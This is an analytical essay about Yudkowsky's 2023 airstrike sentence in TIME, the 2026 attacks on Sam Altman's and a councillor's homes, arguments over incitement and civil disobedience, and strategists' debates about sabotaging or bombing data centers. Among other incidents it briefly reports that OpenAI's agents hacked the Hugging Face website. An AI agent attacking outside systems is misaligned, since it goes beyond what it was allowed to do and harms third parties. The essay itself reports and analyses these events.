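Soares made the general case for this style of advocacy a few months before the book came out, in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argued that listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the advocate seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if she presents it as an obvious and serious problem. He added that she can point out that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI laboratories share the concern.

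Soares's main example of timidity was SB 1047, a California bill that he describes as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for tougher rules. After the governor vetoed the bill in 2024, a friend who had worked on it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too mild. National politicians were talking about AI regulation as a gift to China or to large technology companies, and he took this to mean they had not understood that anyone was worried about extinction. He thought people would find it "fishy" to ask for annual reports to prevent the death of everyone. He admitted that the bill's failure fitted both theories equally well.

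He had two better pieces of evidence. One was a dinner with an elected official, where he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including a superintelligence wiping everyone out, and thought this could begin in as little as three years.

The other was the advance praise for the book. Soares and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said there was no time. They also did well with people they were only very distantly connected to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry. The SB 1047 friend said the endorsements were slightly breaking his or her model of the Overton window.

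Soares was also unusually open about the failures. Few of the famous people who received cold emails replied, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none had agreed to endorse it publicly.

This is decent evidence that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning about extinction, but much weaker evidence about influential people in general. An official who comes to dinner with Soares to talk about AI is more likely than most to be worried about it already. The national security group is more informative because Soares says how many people he asked, but he asked only seven and does not explain how he chose them. Politicians may have avoided public endorsements for ordinary reasons, since endorsing any book carries some risk and little reward. But some would also keep quiet if they thought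 that siding with Yudkowsky and Soares would damage their standing, so the gap between private and public praise is some evidence against the claim that candour had already made the position respectable.

Readers of the essay also disagreed about whether timidity was the problem. One suggested that advocates get so caught up in whether the risk is 25 or 90 percent that they communicate little except uncertainty, and would do better to start with how reckless the situation looks. Another was sceptical and knew of no one who spoke weakly to officials for that reason.

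The larger difficulty in applying Soares's essay to the airstrike sentence is that he was defending candour about the danger, and he never mentions airstrikes or war. An official might respect an advocate for saying plainly that AI could kill everyone and still recoil when the same advocate says that governments should be ready to bomb a country for building a data center, because that asks the official to accept a war.

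The endorsements are slight evidence of how people react to talk of force. The book accepts that states may need to use force, and the endorsers praised it anyway, whatever they thought of that part. But praising a book does not commit anyone to its policies, and the endorsers met the idea after a book's worth of argument, if they read that far. Five of them worked in national security, where people are used to discussing military options. TIME's readers had only a short article, and most had no such background.

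Soares's friend pointed out that even if courage worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023. By 2025, AI had improved a great deal and many eminent researchers had warned about extinction. Someone who had already heard those warnings might take Yudkowsky's demand more calmly than someone who first encountered the subject in March 2023.

Soares's speech at a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 shows that advocates can be candid about the danger of AI without discussing enforcement. About 200 people marched, compared with around 25 at earlier American protests about AI safety, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Soares told them that AI "threatens everybody's life" and that it was wrong to pretend this was normal. The organisers were asking AI companies to agree to pause if all the others did. They left out the details, which Understanding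 AI says helped bring together a larger coalition.

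## The 2026 attacks and the charge of incitement

The month after the San Francisco march, attackers targeted the homes of two men with very different connections to AI. Within days, some critics argued that Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes had helped cause the violence.

### What happened in April

Early on 6 April, someone fired at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither was hurt. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports 13 bullets. Gibson said there were at least 15, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*. He found a note on his doorstep that read "No data centers". The police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident" but did not describe a suspect or a motive. Nobody seems to have reported an arrest since.

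On 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. The authorities allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Texas, threw it, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt at either place. California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, and federal prosecutors brought explosives and firearm charges. According to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026), he denied the attempted murder and arson charges in May.

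Diamond Ward, the public defender for the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, says he was in a mental health crisis and did not want to harm anyone. She called the case a property crime at most, according to El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026), while the district attorney called it a targeted attack on Altman. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that in July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing. There appears to have been no verdict by early December.

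Two days after the fire, police arrested a man and a woman in their twenties for allegedly firing a gun outside Altman's house. The Week's *AI*, a roundup of press comment, gives no motive.

### Fear of extinction and anger at data centers

The Week treated the attacks on Altman and Gibson as parts of one backlash against AI, but the grievances behind them seem to have been different. According to court filings, Moreno-Gama wrote that he hated AI and warned of "impending extinction". The Soufan Center, which studies security threats, says his online record suggests that he began with an interest in AI safety, came to see AI as a threat to human existence, and finally endorsed martyrdom. It also says that police found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors. If these accounts are accurate, he shared Yudkowsky's fear of extinction but supported killing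 people to prevent it, which Yudkowsky had rejected.

Gibson had supported a $500 million data center in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood in his district. Wu, in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*, describes months of protest there by residents who feared environmental damage in an area that industry had already polluted. Their objection did not depend on a theory about superintelligence. The note is the only published clue to the attacker's motive, and it fits the residents' objection better than Yudkowsky's, though it does not show that a resident fired the shots.

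The Soufan Center surveyed hostile online comments and found that much of the hostility was about the concentration of wealth, electricity bills, the environment and officials who ignore local people. The most common threat was to sabotage data centers. This is awkward for anyone defending Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence, in which he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a data center. But people angry about noise or water already have a reason to target data centers, and The Soufan Center does not trace their threats to Yudkowsky.

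### Alioto's case against the sentence

John Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked at Microsoft and Google, argued a few days after the attack on Altman's home that the sentence was violent rhetoric and had contributed to the situation. His opponent was Shapira, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, an episode of the debate show Shapira hosts. Shapira belongs to PauseAI and puts the chance that AI ruins the future at around 50 percent. Alioto's argument has roughly four premises:

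1. An airstrike is violence, and people work in data centers, so asking governments to be willing to carry one out is a call for violence even if the strike would be lawful.
2. Yudkowsky made this call in a mass-market magazine, before any treaty existed, and some readers were likely to misunderstand it.
3. He could have foreseen that talk of violence might lead somebody who misunderstood it to commit violence.
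4. This has now happened.

The first premise is mostly about the meaning of words, and the second is plausible, given how some journalists shortened the passage. Alioto defended the third by arguing that people like Shapira, who reason from present-day AI to the end of the world, can hardly dismiss the much shorter step from talk of airstrikes to an attack. That is a fair challenge to someone who calls the step absurd, but one can accept that rhetoric sometimes leads to violence and still ask whether it did in this case.

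The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, and Alioto gave little support for it. He said he did not know what the suspect believed, though there appeared to be "some similarities" with Shapira's views. He also insisted that Yudkowsky was not responsible for the attack, because the blame belongs to the person who commits the crime. So he argued that the wording was reckless but did not accuse its author of incitement in the legal sense.

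Alioto also objected that violent rhetoric discredits the person who uses it, whether or not any attacker had read the article. His example was Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose opinions nobody can now praise in public because he mailed bombs to people. He urged Shapira to imitate the astronomer Carl Sagan, who campaigned against nuclear weapons through argument, rather than the Weather Underground, a radical group that planted bombs. But Kaczynski and the Weather Underground were discredited because they used bombs, so neither example shows what happens to somebody who says that a government should be willing to use them.

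### Shapira's reply and the problem of non-signatories

Shapira replied that any enforced law or treaty depends on force. Yudkowsky had proposed a treaty, and an airstrike would follow only if someone broke it and refused to stop. Shapira argued that describing the whole proposal as a call for violence names it after its least likely and most unfortunate outcome. He compared the proposal to a policy of shooting a trespasser who is about to blow up the Hoover Dam. Alioto said that this policy was also violent rhetoric, though justified. Shapira answered that by that definition every enforced law is a call for violence, which he thought was a "pathological" way to use the phrase.

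He also said a vaguer sentence might have failed because governments could agree on a ban with a small penalty, such as sanctions costing an offender a billion dollars a year. A country that expected to get rich from superintelligence would pay, he argued, and then everyone would die. Alioto agreed that such a weak penalty would not work, but thought the phrase "sufficient deterrent" would have made the point.

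Alioto then raised the objection that forum readers had made in 2023. Shapira kept describing an attack on a country that had broken the treaty, but Yudkowsky's sentence is about a country that never joined it. Alioto gave the example of France staying out and building a large data center in Paris to stream video games. Nothing in the passage exempts France, although it is an ally and has broken no promise. Alioto is right that the passage covers countries that never joined, but he went too far when he said that it lets one country decide on its own to attack, because Yudkowsky does not say who would decide.

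Shapira partly agreed, saying that if only the United States and China signed the treaty and then bombed France or Russia, one could call that lawless and excessively violent. He preferred to defend a treaty with near-unanimous support at the United Nations, which is easier to justify than what Yudkowsky wrote.

But the objection about France barely supports the claim that the sentence caused an attack. A reader who understands that the proposal covers outsiders learns that governments might bomb a foreign data center, which makes him no more likely to think that he should attack an American executive.

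Near the end of their conversation, Shapira asked what Alioto would have thought if Yudkowsky had written "sufficient enforcement" instead of "airstrike". "I'd agree with him," Alioto said, adding that he would have understood the phrase to include possible military intervention by a broad coalition. He wanted Yudkowsky to keep the violent language for private talks with presidents. That resembles Jeremie Harris's view that some things are better left unsaid, and it likewise means being less candid with voters.

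Alioto's answer is some evidence, though not very strong, that the word "airstrike" lost Yudkowsky a listener who might have tolerated the policy. Alioto thought AI warranted concern but not alarm, and he objected to the title of Yudkowsky's book, so the softer wording might not have persuaded him to support a halt. He was also unclear about what the new wording would fix. He said at one point that he could not accept unilateral action or the lack of protection for allies and civilians, but "sufficient enforcement" sets no such limits either.

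Shapira also changed his mind about the people who heard only violence in the article. He had assumed they were being dishonest, but he came to think that many of them sincerely see a huge difference between "airstrike" and "sufficient enforcement", even when the two could lead to the same bombing.

### Is there a link to the attacker?

The published accounts of Moreno-Gama's manifesto, posts and court filings mention no passage in which he quotes or paraphrases the sentence, no statement to investigators about it, and no record that he had read the article before he turned to violence. Any of these would help connect the sentence to the attack on Altman's home. A message in which he took the sentence as permission for private attacks would be stronger evidence, but the accounts don't mention one. A trial could reveal more of what he wrote.

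The accounts suggest another model. According to The Week, he had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare in 2024. In that killing, as in the attacks the manifesto allegedly recommended, an individual chose an executive as his victim. The airstrike sentence instead describes a state destroying a building in another country. It might still have made violence over AI seem more thinkable in general, but that influence would be very hard to separate from the influence of three years of other alarming statements about AI.

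The evidence linking the attack to fear of extinction is stronger, since the court filings mention that fear. But people who don't want military enforcement also fear extinction. The head of OpenAI signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and in October 2026 Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity". Futurism noted that Michaël Trazzi, an organiser of the March protest, told reporters that the heads of the laboratories themselves say the risk is real. Anyone who blames the attack on talk of extinction therefore has to blame them as well.

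Some critics blame the belief that AI will kill everyone. Shapira cited the writer Sarah Haider, who argues that people who truly hold this belief ought to call for violence or at least condone it. Her argument would apply equally to an advocate who had never mentioned airstrikes. Alioto first called the argument valid, then firmly rejected it once Shapira explained that it meant condoning the attack on Altman's home. The argument is also incomplete, because even someone certain of the danger could think that attacking one executive would stop nothing and would turn the public against the cause.

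In his other emergency debate that week, Shapira faced a harsher opponent, the short seller Steven Balik, who called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist". When Shapira objected that the label was inflammatory, Balik said that Yudkowsky had earned it by mentioning airstrikes. He also said that Yudkowsky was mostly "full of hot air". Balik's account of the tension began with data centers, the vast sums going into AI, and companies that talk mystically about their products while ordinary people feel left out. The airstrikes sentence was again convenient to quote, this time for someone whose main complaints were about other people.

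### How the campaigners responded

Moreno-Gama's connection with PauseAI did more to tie campaigners to the attack than anything in TIME. He had joined the group's server on Discord, a chat platform. The Soufan Center says he posted there regularly, while Shapira says he joined briefly and wrote about 30 messages. Shapira recalls that Moreno-Gama hinted in some of them at taking matters into his own hands, and that other members told him clearly that this was not what they did. Shapira also recalls that Marc Andreessen treated the membership as confirming what Andreessen had said about the movement in 2023. The membership linked PauseAI to the attack by association, although the group's own proposals include no airstrikes.

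PauseAI condemned the attack, and The Soufan Center reports that many other organisations worried about AI also distanced themselves from it. PauseAI already prohibited law-breaking as well as violence. Elmore, who runs its American branch, told Fortune (2026) that she had expelled StopAI's future founders because they wanted to break the law in protests. StopAI allows illegal protest but commits itself to non-violence. Neither group appears to have changed its rules because of the attack.

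Yudkowsky withdrew none of his earlier statements in the essay he wrote after the attack on Altman's house. Within weeks of the attack, MIRI was presenting its treaty as a way to avoid war, but it had been adding limits to its proposals since 2025, so the change of emphasis may be unrelated to the attack.

Nobody seems to have published figures on whether the attack cost these groups members, donations or meetings with officials. The closest figures come from an October 2026 press report, which Formosa Deportiva reposted as *Pull the plug*. Volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked the Hugging Face website in July, and reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation warning. This implies about 50 sign-ups a week just before the hack, but without a figure for March, it is unclear whether the attack had reduced recruitment by then. People still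 joined later, and they seem to have been reacting to news about AI.

### The argument over civil disobedience

By December 2026 the movement was arguing about how drastic its members' actions should be. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates' warnings and their openness to drastic measures. Haider had pointed to the same gap in April and thought consistency required violence, but the people debating it in December were considering hunger strikes and blockades.

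Elliot Callender, 22, was then on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He wanted the company to stop recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI. Davis (2026) reported in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening Outside of Anthropic's* that he also wanted it to stop developing AI altogether and spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. TechSpot reported in *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) that he had eight conditions and would end the strike if Anthropic met any one of them. Another condition was that the company warn users that AI might kill everyone.

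Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes Callender's reasoning that it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go without food for more than 40 days. The same report casts doubt on whether such a treaty would work, because model training is hard to see from outside. Callender's protest harms only him, but his reported demands do not cover what would happen to a country that cheated or refused to sign, which is the question that led Yudkowsky to write about airstrikes.

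StopAI has the most experience of breaking the law for this cause. On a Saturday in February 2025, when OpenAI's offices were closed, its members chained the doors of the company's headquarters and sat in front of them until police removed some of the protesters. KQED quotes one of the founders inviting others to join "this act of civil disobedience". UnHerd (2026) reports that the group argues non-violent movements have succeeded quickly when enough people took part, and that its models include Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. Pull The Plug, a British group of about 300 members that began in January 2026, also favours direct action. Three of its activists interrupted a technology dinner in London that autumn, unfurled a banner and shouted until staff wrestled them out.

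UnHerd notes that AI safety advocates have traditionally worked with laboratories, think tanks and governments, and were cautious about protest because they wanted to be taken seriously. When Guido Reichstadter of StopAI held an earlier 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, some effective altruists objected that it would attract mainly people who already agreed and might encourage others to harm themselves for attention. Others thought their colleagues had dismissed the tactic too quickly. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab suggests that AI campaigners could learn from the variety of tactics in the climate movement, where some groups work on public opinion and others push for specific changes.

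Experiments on radical flanks give some support to both sides, since disruptive groups usually become less popular themselves and moderates sometimes gain a little support. After April, though, a campaigner who chains a door can expect opponents to bring up the Molotov cocktail. PauseAI's rule is easy to explain to a suspicious official, because the group can say that its members never break the law. StopAI's distinction between the laws it breaks and those it would never break is sound, but it takes longer to explain.

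## What officials, experts and security analysts came to accept

Campaigners argued about chained doors and hunger strikes partly because they wanted influential people to listen. By late 2026 many influential people had moved some way towards what Yudkowsky asked for in TIME, but hardly anyone outside MIRI and its readers seems to have accepted both limits on AI and military force to enforce them. Researchers, company heads and legislators called for limits on AI development without proposing force. Some security strategists discussed bombing data centers, but mostly as a way to win the AI race or keep it even, and they did not want to stop everyone.

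### Support for slowing down

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction nine weeks after the TIME article. The signers did not call for a halt or pause. Hendrycks told the New York Times that he kept the statement short because a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. He also described it as a coming-out for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private.

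Officials still had much to learn when the statement came out. At a Senate hearing two weeks earlier, Richard Blumenthal had quoted an old line of Sam Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs. That reading became hard to defend once Altman signed the statement.

Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement went much further and asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. This was a pause rather than a halt because the statement set conditions for lifting the prohibition, though it could last forever if nobody met them. But it covered only superintelligence, so companies could have kept training more capable systems up to some undefined point.

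The signers included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump. Mullen, an admiral, does not fit Andreessen's 2023 portrayal of people who wanted such restrictions as a Californian cult. Mullen and Rice had both spent years weighing military options, but their signatures don't show what they would do about a country that defied the prohibition, because the statement didn't address that.

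The Institute had also kept its access to Congress, even if people in Washington associated airstrikes with everyone who had called for a pause. In September 2025 it held a forum on national security and AGI at the US Capitol with the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945. The Federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) turned the discussion into a "menu of policy options".

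In Britain, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign by December 2025, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary. Their statement did not mention force, and a person could support the regulation they asked for while opposing even a short pause. After briefing more than 70 parliamentarians, ControlAI's staff reported that few had been following AI closely. Those who had not been following it had probably not heard the sentence about airstrikes, in which case it did not influence them.

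The bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026 would stop the construction of new AI data centers until national safeguards were in place, but companies could keep training AI in existing ones. It would address other countries by banning some GPU exports. Two sponsors on the American left are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole would accept, and many people who oppose data centers are worried about electricity bills or jobs rather than extinction.

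In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked governments to "pace" the development of the most advanced systems. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, broke the letter's argument into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously dangerous, and that governments should respond by building the option to slow it down. Having that option would not commit governments to a slowdown. MIRI had asked for similar preparations in 2024 when it proposed an off-switch, but it also wanted governments to use it.

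IFP thought there was good evidence of rapid progress towards automated research, but was much less sure how far automation would accelerate AI or how dangerous it would be. It still favoured some preparation, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* followed with specific measures. IFP wanted to prepare partly because it thought a political backlash might otherwise produce badly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centers. So although IFP was willing to consider slowing AI down, it wanted to prevent laws much like the Sanders bill.

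Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Neither man asked for a halt, and none of the three steps involves force. A country that refused to cooperate would be a problem for the third step, as for any worldwide plan.

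In early 2023, it would have been hard to imagine such people making the statements they made in 2025 and 2026, but those statements stop well short of Yudkowsky's demand. Governments had not agreed on international limits either. In June 2026, Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he described both the race among AI companies and the race between the two superpowers as barely controlled.

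### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang presented the idea of attacking data centers in a form familiar to strategists. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired a national commission on AI and security. At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers and worked for the Pentagon.

The argument starts from two fears a government might have about a rival's most ambitious AI project. A rival that built a superintelligent system could use it to dominate every other country, or could lose control of the system, which could then destroy them. A government with either fear would have reason to sabotage the project, and AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage because they depend on large, fragile data centers. Each government would know that its own project was just as exposed, so none would dare to make an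 open bid for dominance.

This is the reasoning behind MAIM, which the three named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought it already described relations between the leading AI powers, so they were predicting what states would do as well as recommending how to keep the situation stable. A government that felt threatened could escalate through these steps:

1. It spies on the rival's project to find out how far along it is.
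2. It sabotages the project covertly. Hackers or insiders might quietly spoil a training run so that the finished model performs badly.
3. It attacks openly by computer, for instance by disabling a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. It destroys the data center with missiles or bombs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this would probably be unnecessary.
5. It widens the conflict by threatening things that have nothing to do with AI.

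They wanted governments to tell each other about these steps in advance, so that nobody would mistake minor sabotage for the start of a war. They also wanted data centers built away from cities. Yudkowsky had made the same point about clear warnings in March 2023, but in TIME he had gone straight to the fourth step.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rejected a voluntary moratorium on AI. They argued that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and that states would break such a treaty unless someone threatened force. Yudkowsky, who also thought a purely voluntary halt was impossible, proposed backing one with force, while the three gave up on a halt and relied on rivals' threats against each other.

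Schmidt was less guarded in public. In a 2025 talk that ZeroHedge quotes, he imagined being slightly behind a competitor, tampering with the competitor's model, and then running out of gentler options. "Bomb your data center," he said, and asked the audience whether they thought he was insane. He told them that nuclear opponents were having conversations like this, and that "legitimate people" saw preemption as the only solution. Schmidt knows many people in government, so his testimony is useful, but he named nobody, and he was promoting his own proposal, which is more persuasive if officials already think this way.

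Other specialists did take up the subject in published work. That December, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a commentary describing proposals about AGI that ranged from a crash programme to build it to "military preemption" to stop anyone building it (CNAS, 2025). The commentary criticised the habit of sorting people into optimists and doomers, and called for more humility about whether AGI is possible at all.

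Other strategists responded to the same fears without endorsing attacks. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) brings together political scientists, a former OpenAI policy researcher and a RAND strategist to examine how the race might affect war and peace. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would give the first country to build it a smaller military advantage than one might expect, because its enemies would adapt and battlefields would remain difficult. If that is right, governments have less reason to race or to strike first.

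Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also drew on the Cold War, but on a different part of it. They recommended making the American AI industry resilient, so that the country could ride out a crisis and rivals would gain less by starting one. Unlike advocates of a halt, they wanted to avoid disrupting American progress in AI.

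This shows that by 2026 a specialist could analyse the possibility of states bombing data centers, or argue against it, as part of an ordinary career. It does not amount to agreement that states should bomb them.

### Planning to stop China

The most direct discussion of American strikes came in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026. The paper assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific security programme and had worked on Joe Biden's national security staff when Biden was vice president.

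Stokes was fairly sceptical of large claims about AGI. He thought it might never become the main goal for China's AI developers, and that a country which built it would not automatically dominate the world, because it would still have to find uses worth the cost. He listed loss of control as one of five ways AGI could change the balance of power, alongside economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities and political upheaval.

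The executive summary has nine recommendations. Stokes asked the government to open diplomatic channels with China, track progress towards AGI, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China got it first. None of the nine calls for bombing. The closest to military action is that officials rehearse a crisis in which China is about to build AGI, and work out when and how they would step in.

TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as proposing intervention through sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, and as suggesting that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He called attacks with missiles and bombs the final option and the "most dangerous". He also raised the possibility of preventive strikes before China had AGI. Planners would have to work out which buildings to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general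 war.

At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He acknowledged that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China had never crossed. He thought the planning would help officials understand AI as an earlier generation had understood nuclear weapons, by starting with the science and working out what it meant for policy.

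The press shortened what Stokes had said, much as it had shortened Yudkowsky's words. TechRadar's headline presented an option for an exercise as an instruction to bomb. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) was closer to what Stokes had said, since he did want officials to consider strikes. The article appeared in Futurism, which had run the headline about "bombing data centers" in 2023, and Wilkins noted that Yudkowsky had suggested something similar then.

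Some of the reaction was scathing. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking Chinese data centers because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between nuclear powers. TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centers to protect itself, much the same question a forum reader had asked about the TIME article. Under MAIM the answer is more or less yes, because deterrence works only if both countries can make the threat.

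*Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the idea a "dangerous delusion" and compared it to terrorism. It quoted Stokes's words about working back from the science and treated them as an admission that he had set out to influence policy, but he had been explaining how officials learn about a new technology. It also warned that CNAS is close to the US government and that its ideas might become official policy.

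Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, complained that the mainstream American press had largely ignored the study. The newspaper has its own reasons for saying so, but the complaint is consistent with the surviving coverage, which is mostly from technology sites. Editors may have seen nothing shocking in a think tank discussing war with China, or they may have missed the study, since think tanks publish many and few become news.

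OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) states that many people criticised the recommendation as reckless. An AI wrote that summary for a database of AI incidents, and it shows little about what officials thought. No official appears to have publicly endorsed strikes after the study came out, or to have shunned Stokes for raising them.

### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

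By then a country at war had already attacked data centers. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones and, according to press reports, bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March. TechRadar reported that the bombing knocked some American military capabilities offline.

Iran launched these strikes to damage an enemy's infrastructure, as countries at war have long done by hitting bridges and power stations, not to prevent superintelligence. But the strikes gave a real example to anyone who had thought of bombing a data center as science fiction.

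Military writers quickly began warning that data centers could be attacked. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026), written for the Modern War Institute at West Point, said that huge AI campuses would become "strategic high value targets" and might change how the United States plans for war in Asia. AlterNet reported a similar warning from Jason Rathje, a former director of the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, that one strike can cripple a government or weapons system that relies on a single data center.

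This sort of familiarity does little to help the case for a halt and may weaken it. Fortune (2026) described an op-ed by David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who argued, at a time when many Americans were resisting data centers, that they are vital to national security. Someone who sees data centers as military assets will want to defend them and probably build more. They could easily imagine bombing a Chinese data center but would find a treaty that closed American ones absurd.

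### Who would still be building AI afterwards

Proposals to strike data centers can have very different aims, and the clearest way to tell them apart is by who could keep developing AI if the strike worked.

| | Airstrike sentence, 2023 | MAIM, 2025 | Stokes, 2026 | Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop everyone | Stop any state from dominating through AI | Stop China from getting AGI first | Retaliate in a war |
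| Who would attack | Governments that had agreed to a halt | Any threatened rival | The United States | Iran |
| Who could still develop advanced AI | Nobody | Every state, short of a bid for dominance | The United States | Everyone |
| Status | Proposed policy under a future agreement | Prediction and proposed deterrent | Option for officials to study | Reported attacks |

Only the airstrike sentence proposes military enforcement in the strict sense of using force to uphold a halt. An official who accepts Stokes's option has accepted that bombing a data center might be worth the risk of war, but not that her own country should stop. She might well be harder to persuade of a halt than someone who had never thought about strikes, because she already has a plan for dealing with China that lets American companies continue.

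MAIM is closer to Yudkowsky's position. It reflects the same fear that a country could lose control of a superintelligent system, and its threats apply to the United States as much as to China. If the threats worked perfectly, no state would dare to build superintelligence, and the result would resemble a halt without a treaty. MIRI later presented its treaty as a way to avoid war, an argument that is easier to make now that Schmidt and others have said states may attack each other's AI projects.

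The writers' backgrounds and audiences also differed. Schmidt and Stokes had worked with or for the government, so readers would expect them to discuss military options, and they could do so without appearing to have joined a movement. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning about AI and was asking the public to accept the risk of nuclear war on the strength of his argument. He wrote for a mass-market magazine, while CNAS writes mostly for specialists.

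Hendrycks and Schmidt also explained their proposal in TIME, in March 2025, so the venue does not fully explain the difference in reaction. Their proposal did not become notorious the way the airstrike sentence had. They wrote about deterrence between great powers, did not demand that everyone shut down, and were writing after two more years of AI progress. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the milder reaction was due to who made the proposal, or to the public having grown used to the idea.

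The purpose of a strike probably mattered a good deal to officials in Washington. Striking to preserve an American lead would extend a rivalry an official already believes in, but to enforce a halt she would first have to give up that lead and then risk a war to stop anyone else from taking it. Even an official who is used to talk of military force may find a halt odd.

### Did the TIME article cause any of this?

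There is very little evidence that the article led these people to support slowing down AI. Such evidence would include citations of the article, accounts of how it changed their minds, or actions whose timing other causes could not explain.

Many of the best-known supporters had made up their minds before Yudkowsky's reply to the pause letter appeared in TIME. Bengio and Russell had already signed the letter. Bengio later wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his view of how soon machines might match people. Hinton gave a similar reason when he left Google in May 2023, saying he had once thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away and no longer did. Neither Bengio nor Hinton gave the TIME article as his reason.

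The extinction statement came soon enough after the article that the article could have influenced it. The heads of AI companies who had worried in private might have found it easier to speak once Yudkowsky had said something much more alarming. But by the end of May they could also point to the pause letter, which had thousands of signatures, and to Hinton, who was far better known among AI researchers and had just quit his job at Google. Neither the letter nor Hinton had called for airstrikes, and either would have made it easier to speak.

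The statement is better evidence against a large harm. If the airstrike sentence had made it disreputable to worry about extinction, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic probably wouldn't have signed a statement expressing that worry nine weeks later. But the statement included no call for restrictions, so their signatures can't show whether the sentence had made a pause or a halt less respectable.

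The calls for pacing in 2026 had more recent causes. According to IFP, the employees based their argument on the automation of AI research. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and other laboratories had disclosed incidents of their own before his essay came out. A person could have reached Amodei's conclusion from that summer's news without having heard of Yudkowsky.

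The Sanders bill has the most direct connection to Yudkowsky, if his account of advising the people behind it is accurate. They consulted him years after the article and some months after his book. The article may have helped make him someone politicians consult, but his advice led to an export ban, and nothing suggests that they approached him because he had mentioned airstrikes.

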